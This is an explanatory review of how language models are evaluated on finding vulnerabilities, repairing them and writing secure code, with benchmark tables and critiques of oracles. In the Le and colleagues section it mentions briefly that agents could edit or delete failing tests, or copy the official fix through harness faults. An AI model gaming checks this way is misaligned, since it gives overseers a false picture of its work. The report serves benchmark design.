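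| Tool | Known flaws found (of 110) | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 | 163 | 40% |
| Claude Code | 65 | 244 | 27% |
| CodeQL (static analyser) | 15 | 1,131 | 1.3% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 (specialised) | 2 | 78 | 2.6% |
| KNighter with GPT-5.4 (specialised) | 0 | 0 | – |

Each of the two general agents found about 60% of the flaws, far more than any other tool. Their true precision may be higher than the figures in the table, because a real but previously unknown bug they reported would count as a false alarm.

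The agents usually missed leaks because they did not recognise a project's own memory-handling functions or did not examine the code that used them. In one case, both agents searched a file of more than 17,000 lines and overlooked the function that allocated the memory. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a complete list of the functions that allocate and release memory, Codex found 45 of the 50 leaks, up from 34, and Claude Code found 48, up from 40, so the agents could evidently reason about most of these flaws once they knew where to look.

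The team also ran all eleven tools on 24 live projects and parts of projects, and 5,896 of the 6,442 sampled warnings (92%) were judged false. That figure pools very different tools. For the best tool, the share was 9% in C and C++ and 32% in Java. Codex did most of the labelling, with people checking a sample, which is a concern because Codex was also one of the tools being tested.

### Why do reports of real bugs look so much better?

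By contrast, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review whose team includes NIST researchers, collected many reports of models finding real bugs in large numbers. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners in April 2026. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. In October 2026, 94.5% of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports on one company's codebase proved true. About 2,600 public CVE records now credit a system built on a language model with finding the flaw.

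Part of the conflict arises because the studies use different measures. These percentages are precision, which Lbath and colleagues chose because people can check every reported bug but cannot count the ones a system misses. If a program has 100 bugs and an agent reports ten of them plus one false alarm, its precision is 91% and its recall is 10%. In a paired test, the model has to judge every function, so it cannot choose which cases to report.

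RepoAudit did well in one setting but poorly on projects that nobody had configured it for. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported in 2025. In the test by Li and colleagues, it found only 2 of the 110 known flaws, even with a newer model. By default, RepoAudit recognizes only a few common functions for allocating and releasing memory. When given the complete list of these functions, it found 24 of the 50 memory leaks instead of none.

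Tools probably explain more of the gap than anything else. An agent can run the program to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which a model answering yes or no about a function cannot do. If an agent checked the 1,070 alarms from the base-rate example and kept 90% of the real flaws and 1% of the false alarms, 72 real flaws and about 10 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 7.5% to 88% with no change to the original detector. Much of the academic literature leaves out such systems. Basic and Giaretta, for example, excluded studies centred on agents from their review.

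Results also depend on how recent the model is. In 2024, models mostly carried out single steps in systems that people had designed. By mid-2025, agents were finding and confirming flaws without human help, and agents running on open-weight models reached the same stage in April 2026. But a model's release date doesn't explain all the differences in results. Around June 2025, companies judged 72% of 886 reports from an agent called XBOW to be genuine, yet GPT-5, released later that summer, got only 23.1% of the Java pairs right.

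A lack of human checking explains some of the worst results. Lbath and colleagues report that about 5% of reports made in 2025 to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, were confirmed, compared with 97% for the encryption library wolfSSL. Anyone can paste a model's answer into a bug report, and many people who wrote to curl had probably not checked theirs. Curl's maintainer found most such reports invalid in 2025, but by 2026 described a high volume of good ones. Human checking explains less of the best results, because people assessed those findings after the agents had finished.

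A maintainer in 2026 can therefore have good reason to trust a bug report from a strong agent, especially if it includes a proof of concept. A report that finds no bugs is much weaker evidence that the code is safe. The two general agents in the repository test missed about 40% of the known C and C++ flaws, and the precision figures for newer systems don't measure how many flaws they miss.

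## When a model repairs a vulnerability, how is the repair judged?

A correct bug report still leaves somebody with a bug to fix, and a bad fix can be worse than none because people stop worrying about the flaw. Suppose a model has to repair the weather program's `reading` function and returns this patch:

```c
int reading(int month) {
    return -1;
}
```

The program no longer reads past the end of the list, but it also no longer reports any temperatures. Whether this empty patch counts as a success depends on the oracle. The table lists the usual oracles, roughly from weakest to strongest.

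| Oracle | What it checks | Verdict on the empty patch | A right patch it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | How closely the patch matches the developers' fix | Rejects | One that does the same thing in different words |
| Static analyser | Whether a suspicious pattern remains in the code | Accepts | One whose bounds check the analyser cannot follow |
| Model as judge | Whether the patch looks right to another model | Probably rejects | One that looks unlike the developers' fix |
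| Proof of concept | Whether the known input still triggers the flaw | Accepts | One that reports an error where the PoC expects -1 |
| The project's own tests | Whether existing behaviour still works | Rejects, if any test asks for a real month | One that changes behaviour an outdated test expects |
| Human review | Whether the patch makes sense to an expert | Rejects | One that the reviewer misunderstands |
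| Formal proof | Whether a stated property holds for every input covered | Accepts, if the property is only memory safety | One for which nobody finds a proof |

### Comparing a patch with the developers' fix

Benchmarks still use the weaker oracles because running a repaired program takes a lot of preparation. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 CVEs in Python, JavaScript and Go for *PATCHEVAL* and spent up to two hours on each trying to get a working PoC. They succeeded for 230. Even where a public PoC existed, they got fewer than half to run. For the other 770 vulnerabilities, the benchmark can only compare a model's patch with the official one.

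The strictest comparison accepts only a patch identical to the right fix. It would reject `if (month > 11 || month < 0) return -1;`, which is the right fix with its two conditions swapped. Softer measures such as CodeBLEU give partial credit for shared words and code structure. They would give a high score to `if (month < 0 || month > 12) return -1;`, which differs from the right fix by one digit and still lets a caller read one place past the end of the array.

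### Looking for insecure patterns

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, asked open-weight models to fix 21 short programs, each with one well-known weakness. A repair counted as successful if it removed an insecure text pattern and included a secure one. By that rule, 77% of the 131 repairs succeeded. In another 16%, the model removed the insecure code without adding the defence. A patch could, for example, delete an outdated function for scrambling passwords and store the passwords unscrambled.

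A scanner that checks only for the insecure pattern would therefore have passed about 93% of the repairs. Rashidi's two-sided rule is better, but it can't check whether the new defence works, and it would reject a sound defence that is missing from its list. A full static analyser such as CodeQL traces data through the program instead of matching text, but it still reports only the kinds of mistake it has rules for.

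### Asking another model

Wei and colleagues also tested two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, as judges. They gave each model the vulnerability's description, the official fix and the candidate patch, and asked whether the candidate was valid. On the runnable cases, the models' verdicts matched the test results 76–81% of the time. They suggest that such a judge is a practical substitute when an approximate answer is enough.

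That seems too generous. Between 77% and 81% of the three models' patches failed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch unread would have agreed with the tests about as often. One judge approved a patch to the monitoring program Grafana because it built a database connection safely, but the patch used an undefined name and the program would not compile. The judges also rejected some working patches that looked different from the official fix.

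### Does the proof of concept still work?

Running the program avoids these mistakes. In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the complete source of the vulnerable files from 23 Python CVEs. A model had to find the flaw and return a patch in a standard format that software can apply automatically. The team then ran the original proof-of-concept exploit on patched and unpatched copies of the program, and counted the repair if the exploit worked on the unpatched copy and failed on the patched one.

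Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 5 of the 23, DeepSeek-R1 repaired 4, DeepSeek-V3 repaired 3 and GPT-4o repaired none. With only 23 tasks, these rates are very uncertain.

Many attempts produced no patch that the oracle could test. DeepSeek-V3 declared the code safe or returned no patch in 20 of the 23 cases. Its three patches all worked, and all corrected the same mistake, an unsafe way of loading data files. GPT-4o returned no patch in 11 cases, and none of the patches it did return applied cleanly. A patch with missing line numbers can fail to apply even if the idea behind it is right.

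The test can also be too lenient. It includes no functional tests, so the empty patch would pass, and Wang and colleagues call a failed PoC "necessary, not sufficient". When they ran DeepSeek-V3 inside SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model explore and edit code, its score doubled to 6 of 23, the highest in the study. DeepSeek-V3 tended to filter suspicious input, whereas other models changed the program's core logic. Filtering blocked the PoCs but may have left some underlying flaws unfixed.

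In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), a prototype wrote patches for 23 vulnerabilities, 11 of them in an independent project. All 23 patches stopped the proof of concept (PoC), which worked again when the patch was removed. The paper states that this result does not measure general correctness or whether maintainers would accept the patches.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a passing patch may guard the place where the program crashed but leave the original mistake reachable by another route. In *P2Patch* (2026), an automated search looked for another way to trigger the same flaw after a patch had passed validation. Across 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java, it found one in 41% of runs.

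### The project's own tests

Existing tests catch many patches that stop the PoC by breaking something else. In PatchEval, DeepSeek-V3's patches stopped the PoC for 53 of the 230 runnable vulnerabilities. Twelve of those patches then failed a functional test, which left 41 repairs (18% of the 230).

PatchEval tested ten models and three agents, normally with one patch per vulnerability. The standard prompt contained the vulnerable function, a description of the flaw, and an example of an earlier fix for the same type of weakness, so the setting was not strictly zero-shot. Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 52 of the 230 vulnerabilities, and SWE-agent running the same model repaired 53, or 23%. Without the example and the description of the flaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired 29 and DeepSeek-V3 repaired 25.

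Small repairs were much easier. On average, the models and agents repaired about a third of the vulnerabilities whose official fix changes one to five lines, and about 8% of those whose fix changes more than 20. In total, 98 vulnerabilities were repaired by at least one of the 13 systems, but only five were repaired by all 13.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52 to 134 when it received its test results and could revise its patch over ten rounds. The same tests provided both the feedback and the score, so some of the additional patches may pass them without removing the flaw.

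Ordinary tests alone are a poor check on security. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) examined 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities, all written by a Google Gemini Flash model that the paper identifies as both 2.0 and 3.0. The model wrote five patches per vulnerability from a zero-shot prompt that named the type of weakness, and one patch was lost to a technical fault. To count as correct, a patch had to compile, pass a test for the vulnerability, and pass the project's full test suite.

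| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and passed the project's tests | 79 | 24.8% |
| Left the vulnerability but passed the project's tests | 33 | 10.3% |
| Removed the vulnerability but failed the project's tests | 1 | 0.3% |
| Failed on both | 164 | 51.4% |
| Did not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

Of the 112 patches that passed the project's tests, 33 (29%) left the vulnerability in place. Only one patch had the same fault as the empty patch. Al-Maamari attributes all 164 patches that failed the tests and left the vulnerability in place to a wrong repair strategy. Results also varied by type of flaw. The model fixed 45% of the infinite loops it attempted but none of the 40 input-validation cases.

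The study also reports average scores of 0.83 for keeping functionality and 0.25 for fixing security, and concludes that the model preserves existing behaviour well. But the functionality score is the share of the project's tests that pass, so a patch that changed nothing would score close to 1. The median patch scored 0.999. A patch that fails one test in a thousand would also score 0.999, but it appears as broken in the table.

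Al-Maamari also argues that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help, because hardly any patches came close to a perfect score. That doesn't follow, because a patch that nearly works gets no credit on the security test. In PatchEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with feedback, which suggests that refinement can help.

The harness, the software that runs the tests, can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that when researchers re-ran patches from before language models, some did not pass the tests as intended, and others passed but broke functionality. In one setup for the programming language PHP, the patched program helped determine whether its own tests passed.

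### Tests that came with the official fix

When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test that shows how the corrected code should behave. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used these tests as an additional oracle. The study covered 112 historical bugs from 84 projects, with 62 bugs in Go, 25 in C or C++, and 25 in Rust. Each patch had to build, stop the PoC in all ten runs, pass the project's existing tests, and then pass the developers' new test.

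One of their examples is a real case similar to the empty patch. PHP's `range` function builds a list of values between two endpoints, and a bug made it crash on certain mixtures of input types. The developers corrected the faulty type check. A more defensive patch could refuse every such mixture, which would also stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeral written as text. The developers' new test checks this case, and the defensive patch fails it.

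Le and colleagues ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude on all 112 bugs, using the coding agent OpenCode.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed existing tests | Passed developers' new test | PoC-stopping patches that failed the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

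Opus 4.7 would score close to perfect on a benchmark based on PoCs alone, but about a third of its apparent successes fail the developers' tests. Nearly every patch passes the existing tests, so they hardly help distinguish good patches from bad ones.

Le and colleagues report that, over the whole period from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the rate on the developers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points and the PoC rate by 12.5. These figures contradict their statement that results on the developers' tests improved much more slowly than results on the PoCs. The newer model was better at both real repair and suppressing symptoms, though a wide gap between the two rates remains.

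A patch can fail a developers' test without being wrong. If the weather program's developers test for -1, a patch that handles month 40 with a clear error message will fail, even though some maintainers might prefer it. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on patch quality. Opus 4.7 probably repaired between 61% and 90% of the bugs acceptably.

The study also measured how much the setup affects the score. With Sonnet 4.0, instructions for building and testing the project raised the PoC rate on C and C++ bugs from 72% to 92%, though that is a difference of only five bugs in a single run. On the Go bugs, showing the agent a readable PoC mostly helped it pass the PoC test. The PoC rate rose from 69% to 95%, but the rate on the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

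Some good patches failed because of the harness. In one Go project, the agent fixed the flaw correctly and also extended the project's test file. The developers' new test changed the same lines, so the harness could not add it and recorded a failure. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. In another setup, the agent Claude Code tried to consult a second model before each command, but the harness had no connection to that model, so every command waited about two minutes. On a large project, this delay could make an agent run out of time. Other faults let agents find and copy the official fix.

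Le and colleagues also looked for the same weaknesses in 13 existing benchmarks and data sets. They examined each one's design but did not rerun it, so the rejection rates in the table apply only to their own 112 bugs. SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix accept a patch if it stops the PoC. VJBench uses only the project's tests, while PatchAgent and Vul4C use both the PoC and the tests. Four of the benchmarks run the project's tests on code that the agent has edited, so an agent could alter or delete a test that its patch fails. All five benchmarks for agents have at least one of the weaknesses. The survey did not cover PatchEval or VulnRepairEval.

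Their recommendations to benchmark designers are to:

- publish the exact prompt, tools and default settings;
- report scores both with and without any PoC or build instructions in the prompt;
- report results on developers' tests alongside PoC results;
- keep the official fix and its tests where the agent cannot reach them;
- watch closed agents for hidden behaviour, such as calls to other models;
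- count a test that the harness could not add as a harness error, separate from a bad patch;
- publish the reason for each failure as well as the pass rate.

The third recommendation would probably change published scores the most, but it works only where the official fix included a test. Le and colleagues left out bugs whose fixes had no test, and they acknowledge that their data set therefore leans towards well-maintained projects.

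### Human review

An expert can recognise a patch that passes every test for the wrong reason, as Pearce and colleagues did when they read the Codex patches. *DynaFix* (2025), a study of general bug repair, used a common procedure in which two researchers independently compared each test-passing patch with the developers' fix, accepted different code if it had the same effect, and resolved disagreements by discussion. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes such manual review as usually reliable but too much work for today's backlogs of vulnerabilities.

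Experts make mistakes too. For PatchEval, four security researchers cut each of the 1,000 official fixes down to its essential lines. Eight senior experts then checked the results and revised 103. Official fixes can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite cases in the Python projects PyYAML, Pillow and Django where a later CVE covered something an earlier fix had missed. A reviewer who treats the official fix as the right answer may approve a patch that has the same gap.

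### Formal proof

A formal proof can establish a property for every input in a stated range, whereas tests check only particular inputs and reviewers can overlook things. Language models are well suited to writing such proofs because a separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

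Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest use of this approach on everyday software so far. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. For some libraries, Claude first patched bugs it had found. Verification on this scale used to be impractical. The proof for one operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

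EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points. An entry point is a small program that feeds data into a library so that testers can try huge numbers of generated inputs, which is called fuzzing. Fuzzing can find crashes but can't rule them out. Claude proved that each of these programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.

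For a memory bug, a proof is much stronger evidence than a PoC that no longer works, because it rules out every other route to a crash from the same entry point. It doesn't cover parts of the library that the entry point does not reach, or inputs larger than those it considers. The proofs apply only to sequential programs and assume a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, so the same library compiled for a different processor would need its own proof. They also don't cover flaws that cause no crash, such as a program showing one customer another customer's bank statement.

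Nor does such a proof establish that the software does its job. A proof that `reading` never reads outside its list would hold for the empty patch, which reads nothing at all. To exclude that patch, someone has to state what the function is for:

```
if 0 ≤ month ≤ 11:   reading(month) = temps[month]
otherwise:           reading(month) = -1
```

A complete specification of a lookup function's correct behaviour takes two lines. Nobody has one for a web browser, so a proof about a browser repair will cover only selected properties, and tests and reviewers will have to check the rest.

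### Are the 2025 scores still current?

The scores of around 20% from VulnRepairEval and PatchEval are for models from 2025 and earlier. Opus 4.7 is the newest model in these repair studies, so they don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026. Given the improvement from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, current models would probably score higher still.

Even in 2025, repair rates varied widely between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out within weeks of each other, but Sonnet 4.0 stopped the PoC for 78% of the bugs collected by Le and colleagues, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 25% of the runnable PatchEval vulnerabilities. Sonnet 4.0 worked as an agent that could build and test the code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one attempt without tools. The programming languages and types of flaw also differed, so the two figures don't show which model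 was better at repair.

PoCs alone will soon not be enough to distinguish the leading models. Opus 4.7's repairs failed to stop the PoC for only 11 of the 112 bugs in the reliability study, but they failed the developers' tests for 44.

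## How secure is the code that models write?

Researchers test whether models write secure code when the request doesn't mention security, because the person who asked for the code may never check it for flaws. Repair tests, by contrast, start from a flaw that somebody has already found.

### An ordinary request

Suppose a developer asks a model for a C function that returns the temperature for a given month from the list `temps`. The model may well write the original version of `reading`, which has no bounds check. The function gives the right answer for all twelve months, so the developer has no reason to suspect a flaw.

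A test of secure code generation recreates this situation. The prompt does not mention security, hidden functional tests check that the code works, and a second oracle checks for the weakness that the task is likely to produce. For `reading`, a security test could ask for month 40 and check that the program does not read outside its list. The test should accept any safe response, such as -1 or an error message.

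### Why score security and function together?

An empty function, like the empty patch, can pass every security check. A model that often writes broken code can likewise score higher on security than it should.

In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) scored security separately from whether the code worked. On their code-completion tasks, 79.0% of the programs from Qwen1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, counted as secure, compared with 72.8% of GPT-4o's. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, the small model solved 27.8% and GPT-4o solved 90.2%. These figures don't show how many of the small model's "secure" programs worked.

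Publishing a security score next to a functional score isn't enough either. The table shows three invented models that each attempted the same 100 tasks once.

| Model | Secure | Correct | Secure and correct | Correct but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always returns an empty function) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

B and C have identical scores in the first two columns, but B wrote 50 usable programs and C wrote 40. A model with those two scores could have written anywhere from 40 to 60 usable programs, so finding the actual number requires running both checks on each program.

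A developer who accepts every program that passes its functional tests faces a different risk, which is the share of those programs that are insecure. That share is 30 of 80 (37.5%) for B and 40 of 80 (50%) for C.

### From snippets to tested functions

Early benchmarks measured only security. CyberSecEval, which Meta released in 2023, has a model write short pieces of code and searches them for known insecure patterns. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, 2026) point out that its detector catches only 79% of the insecure code that people identify by hand. They also note that the benchmark never checks whether the code works, so a model could get full marks for code that doesn't work if the detector found no insecure patterns in it.

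*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the same program is both functional and secure. Its 119 tasks, in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python, cover 31 CWEs. The model receives the start of a source file, which contains the libraries it may use, the function's name and inputs, and a comment on what the function should do. The model then writes the function's body. Each task has functional tests, a security test and two reference solutions, one safe and one deliberately unsafe. Both solutions pass the functional tests, but only the safe one passes the security test, which confirms that the security test can distinguish them.

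Santos de Moura and colleagues used these tasks to compare 32 models from seven families, generating 100 programs per task with each model. For GPT-4o, 30% of all programs worked but were insecure. This share fell to about 10% for GPT-5 and then rose to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell by about 9 percentage points from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. In every family, the newest large model wrote secure and correct code more often than the oldest one.

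Google's models also improved for anyone who uses only code that works. About 30% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's working programs were insecure, down from about 44% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The proportion of all programs that worked but were insecure fell only from about 31% to 28%, because the newer model produced more working programs overall (94%, against 69% for the older model).

Some weaknesses persist in nearly every model. When a task involves logging a message, their code usually writes it to the log unchanged, so an outsider who controls the message can forge extra log entries. Removing line breaks from the message would prevent this.

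The programming language can matter more than the model. When the task was to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library doesn't run unless the programmer names the accepted algorithm, so models name it. But when the task was to load a data file, 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, and none of the working JavaScript programs were. The Python prompt already imported an unsafe loader and most models used it, so the prompt partly explains this result.

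### Whole applications and repositories

Developers usually want more than a single function from a coding agent. BaxBench has models write the server side of a web application from scratch. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks. After the functional tests, it attacks the finished application and counts the code as secure only if no attack succeeds.

SusVibes tests models on existing projects, which average 236,000 lines of code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built its 186 Python tasks from real security fixes, covering 79 CWEs in the current version. For each fix, they took the version just before it, used an agent to remove the whole vulnerable feature, and had another agent write a request for that feature. They used the tests that came with the original fix as the security tests. They kept a task only if the vulnerable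 version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. People then checked the security tests and rewrote any that would reject a safe solution merely for being different.

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet completed the most features correctly (57.0%), but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. One solution, a password check for the web framework Django, gave correct answers but ran faster in some cases than in others. An outsider could use this timing difference, which an ordinary functional test would not detect, to learn which usernames exist.

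*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages into 450 tasks. Each vulnerability appears in three versions, in which the agent has to fill in missing functions, write missing files, or rebuild a whole section of the project. Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, had the highest secure-and-correct score of the six agents tested. The best agent got all three versions right for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

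The table gives recent results for all four benchmarks. The CWEval and BaxBench scores come from *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The SusVibes scores come from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) and are averaged over three scaffolds.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Models | Correct | Secure and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | One function | Leading closed models, October 2026 | – | 73–75% |
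| BaxBench | A web application's server side | Leading closed models, October 2026 | – | 56–59% |
| SusVibes | A feature in an existing project | GPT-5.4 | 69% | 20% |
| SusVibes | A feature in an existing project | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 21% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Functions, files or a section of a project | Six agents | 74–91% | 16–25% |

On SusVibes, newer models complete many more features than Claude 4 Sonnet did, but their working code is only slightly more secure. The share of working code that was insecure was 79% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 75% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 71% for GPT-5.4. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports a smaller gap between functional and security results: 38 to 44 percentage points for the leading models, compared with 49 and 61 points for the two models in the table. Different models and setups could explain the smaller gap.

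When Wu and colleagues gave agents a larger part of the same project to write, fewer solutions worked, but security did not get worse. This is evidence against the explanation that repository scores are low because writing more code offers more chances to make a mistake.

The choice of flaws is a more likely reason. The repository tasks come from real mistakes by experienced developers, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the hardest public cases. They also found that agents almost never wrote secure code when security depended on an unstated policy. For example, a model can't restrict the weather program's readings to paying customers if it has no information about the customers. Some of these failures are arguably due to incomplete requests, although a careful developer would look for the rule elsewhere in the project or ask.

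### Does asking for secure code help?

The obvious remedy is to mention security in the prompt. The table shows the effect on BaxBench and SusVibes. The BaxBench figures are from published results cited in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026).

| Benchmark and model | Prompt | Correct | Secure and correct | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
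| | General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
| | Reminder naming the weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| | Model first lists likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| | Reminder naming the weaknesses | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

On BaxBench, a single general instruction to follow good security practice helped a lot. More specific advice helped further, but it also broke some applications. The SusVibes agents scored 11.8% in the main experiment with a general security reminder already in the prompt. The number of secure and correct solutions rose from 22 to 28 out of 186 when the prompt named the exact weakness, but that increase could easily be chance.

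For *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated harmless Python programming tasks from MITRE's descriptions of common weaknesses and kept those for which a model's code triggered a warning from Semgrep, a static analyser. On 250 of these tasks, frontier models wrote code that triggered a warning 23% of the time on average, even when the prompt asked for secure production code and described the relevant weakness. Among programs that passed their functional tests, the rate was still above 13%.

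The team kept only tasks that had already produced a warning, so these rates don't apply to everyday programming. Einstein and colleagues call their results a lower bound because Python prevents many of the memory bugs found in other languages. They are right about Python, but selecting tasks this way raises the rate, so the figure isn't a lower bound on what a typical user would see.

They also used Semgrep's warnings to improve the models' standing instructions automatically over many rounds. This cut the rate of insecure code by up to 48% and left functional results about the same. As with the retries in PatchEval, the feedback and the final score came from the same source, so some of the gain may not reflect safer code.

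An experiment by Le, Jang and colleagues suggests that this worry depends on the source of the feedback. They had GPT-5.4 mini revise its CWEval programs over five rounds and scored the results with tests that the feedback tool had no access to. When the feedback came from CodeQL warnings, the secure-and-correct score rose by 6.7 points. When it came from another model judging the source code, security improved by 16 points according to that model, but the secure-and-correct score did not change.

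A developer can also test the code after it is written and send the failures back to the model. In *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, Cheng (2026) tried this on three versions of a course website, written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. All three worked, but between them they failed 26 security tests. For each failure, a model diagnosed the problem and wrote a patch, then Cheng reran the security test and all the functional tests.

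ChatGPT-5 and GLM-5, an open-weight model, each fixed 8 of the 26 failures after one attempt without breaking anything else. With a second attempt available, ChatGPT-5 fixed 17 and GLM-5 fixed 20. Across combinations of model and language, the share of failures fixed ranged from 0% to 54% after one attempt and from 50% to 86% with a second. The second prompt could also include more of the surrounding code, so the improvement isn't due only to the extra attempt. Three of the six combinations ended with one broken functional test each.

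Every repair prompt contained the failing security test, so Cheng's results show how well models repair code when they are given a specific failure to fix. Someone still has to write the security tests that identify those failures.

### Code from real conversations

Benchmark prompts are artificial, so Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, studied code from DevGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly. They ran four static analysers on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code and checked selected warnings by hand. In October 2024 they confirmed 32 security issues, 22 in model-written code and 10 in code that users had pasted in. They repeated the study in September 2025 with more conversations and confirmed 56 issues, 31 in model-written code and 25 in users' code.

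The model-written code came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4o only reviewed code, in the first round, and detected 18 of the 32 issues. In the second round, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each detected between 44 and 46 of the 56 issues. The newer models may be better reviewers, but they also reported additional problems in every file, including one in a harmless line that prints a fixed message, and a reviewer that flags more code will catch more real issues. The first version of the paper and its data were also online by then, which could have raised their scores.

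Belozerov and colleagues conclude that model-written code is about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as code written by developers. They counted 31 issues in the models' code and 25 in the users', but these counts can't support that conclusion without the amount of code each group wrote. If the models wrote four-fifths of the code, they produced less than a third as many issues per line as the users, but if they wrote half, they produced about a quarter more. The users' code is also an unusual sample, since people often paste code into a chatbot because something is wrong with it.

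### What would people have written?

None of the benchmark scores above comes with a score for human developers given the same requests, so it is unclear whether an insecure share of 70% or more is worse than developers would produce. SusVibes does contain an indirect human result. In every task, the version of the feature that developers originally wrote passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, so those developers would score 100% for function and 0% for security on this benchmark.

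That comparison would be unfair to people, because Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which developers had failed and left out the many features that developers got right the first time. Einstein and colleagues chose tasks on which models had failed, so people would probably look good on those. Neither set of tasks can show whether models or developers write safer code in general.

The more direct evidence is all old. Belozerov and colleagues describe a study by Hamer that used CodeQL to compare Java code from ChatGPT with answers on the forum Stack Overflow. It found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code, about 18% fewer than the 302 in the forum's. However, forum answers are often quick illustrations, and the people who wrote them may have expected readers to add the safety checks. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less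 secure code than developers without one, and felt more confident about it. Assistants then were much weaker than current models.

A fair comparison of developers and models would choose tasks without regard to who had failed them, give both groups the same prompts, and run the same hidden tests on their code. CWEval would be a practical place to start because its reference solutions average about ten lines, so a developer could attempt many of its tasks in a day.

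## What does a comparison with IDE quick fixes and test-repair models show?

Researchers can compare a language model with existing tools even when nobody has measured how well people do the task. For test maintenance, these tools include code editors, which correct simple errors by rule, and a few small models trained only to repair broken tests. A general-purpose model that can't beat either of them is hard to justify for this job.

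Outdated tests are a nuisance because each time one fails, someone has to work out that the test is wrong and the program is fine. *Automated Test Case Repair Using Language Models* (Yaraghi, Holden and colleagues, 2024) cites two analyses of open-source projects in which broken tests accounted for 14% and 22% of test failures.

### What can an IDE quick fix repair?

An integrated development environment (IDE) is a code editor with tools for building and testing programs. IntelliJ IDEA, JetBrains' IDE for Java, checks code as the developer writes it. According to JetBrains' *Intention actions*, a red bulb next to a line means that the editor has found a problem and can offer a correction, called a quick fix. Many of these problems are compiler errors, which stop the program from building. A related feature, auto-import, adds the line that tells Java where to find a class.

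Suppose the weather program were written in Java and its security test contained this line:

```java
assertEquals(-1, weather.reading(40));
```

The line calls `reading` for month 40 and checks that the result is -1. If another version of the program names the method `getReading`, the test no longer compiles. The editor can detect that `reading` doesn't exist and suggest the similar name, so the developer repairs the test with a click.

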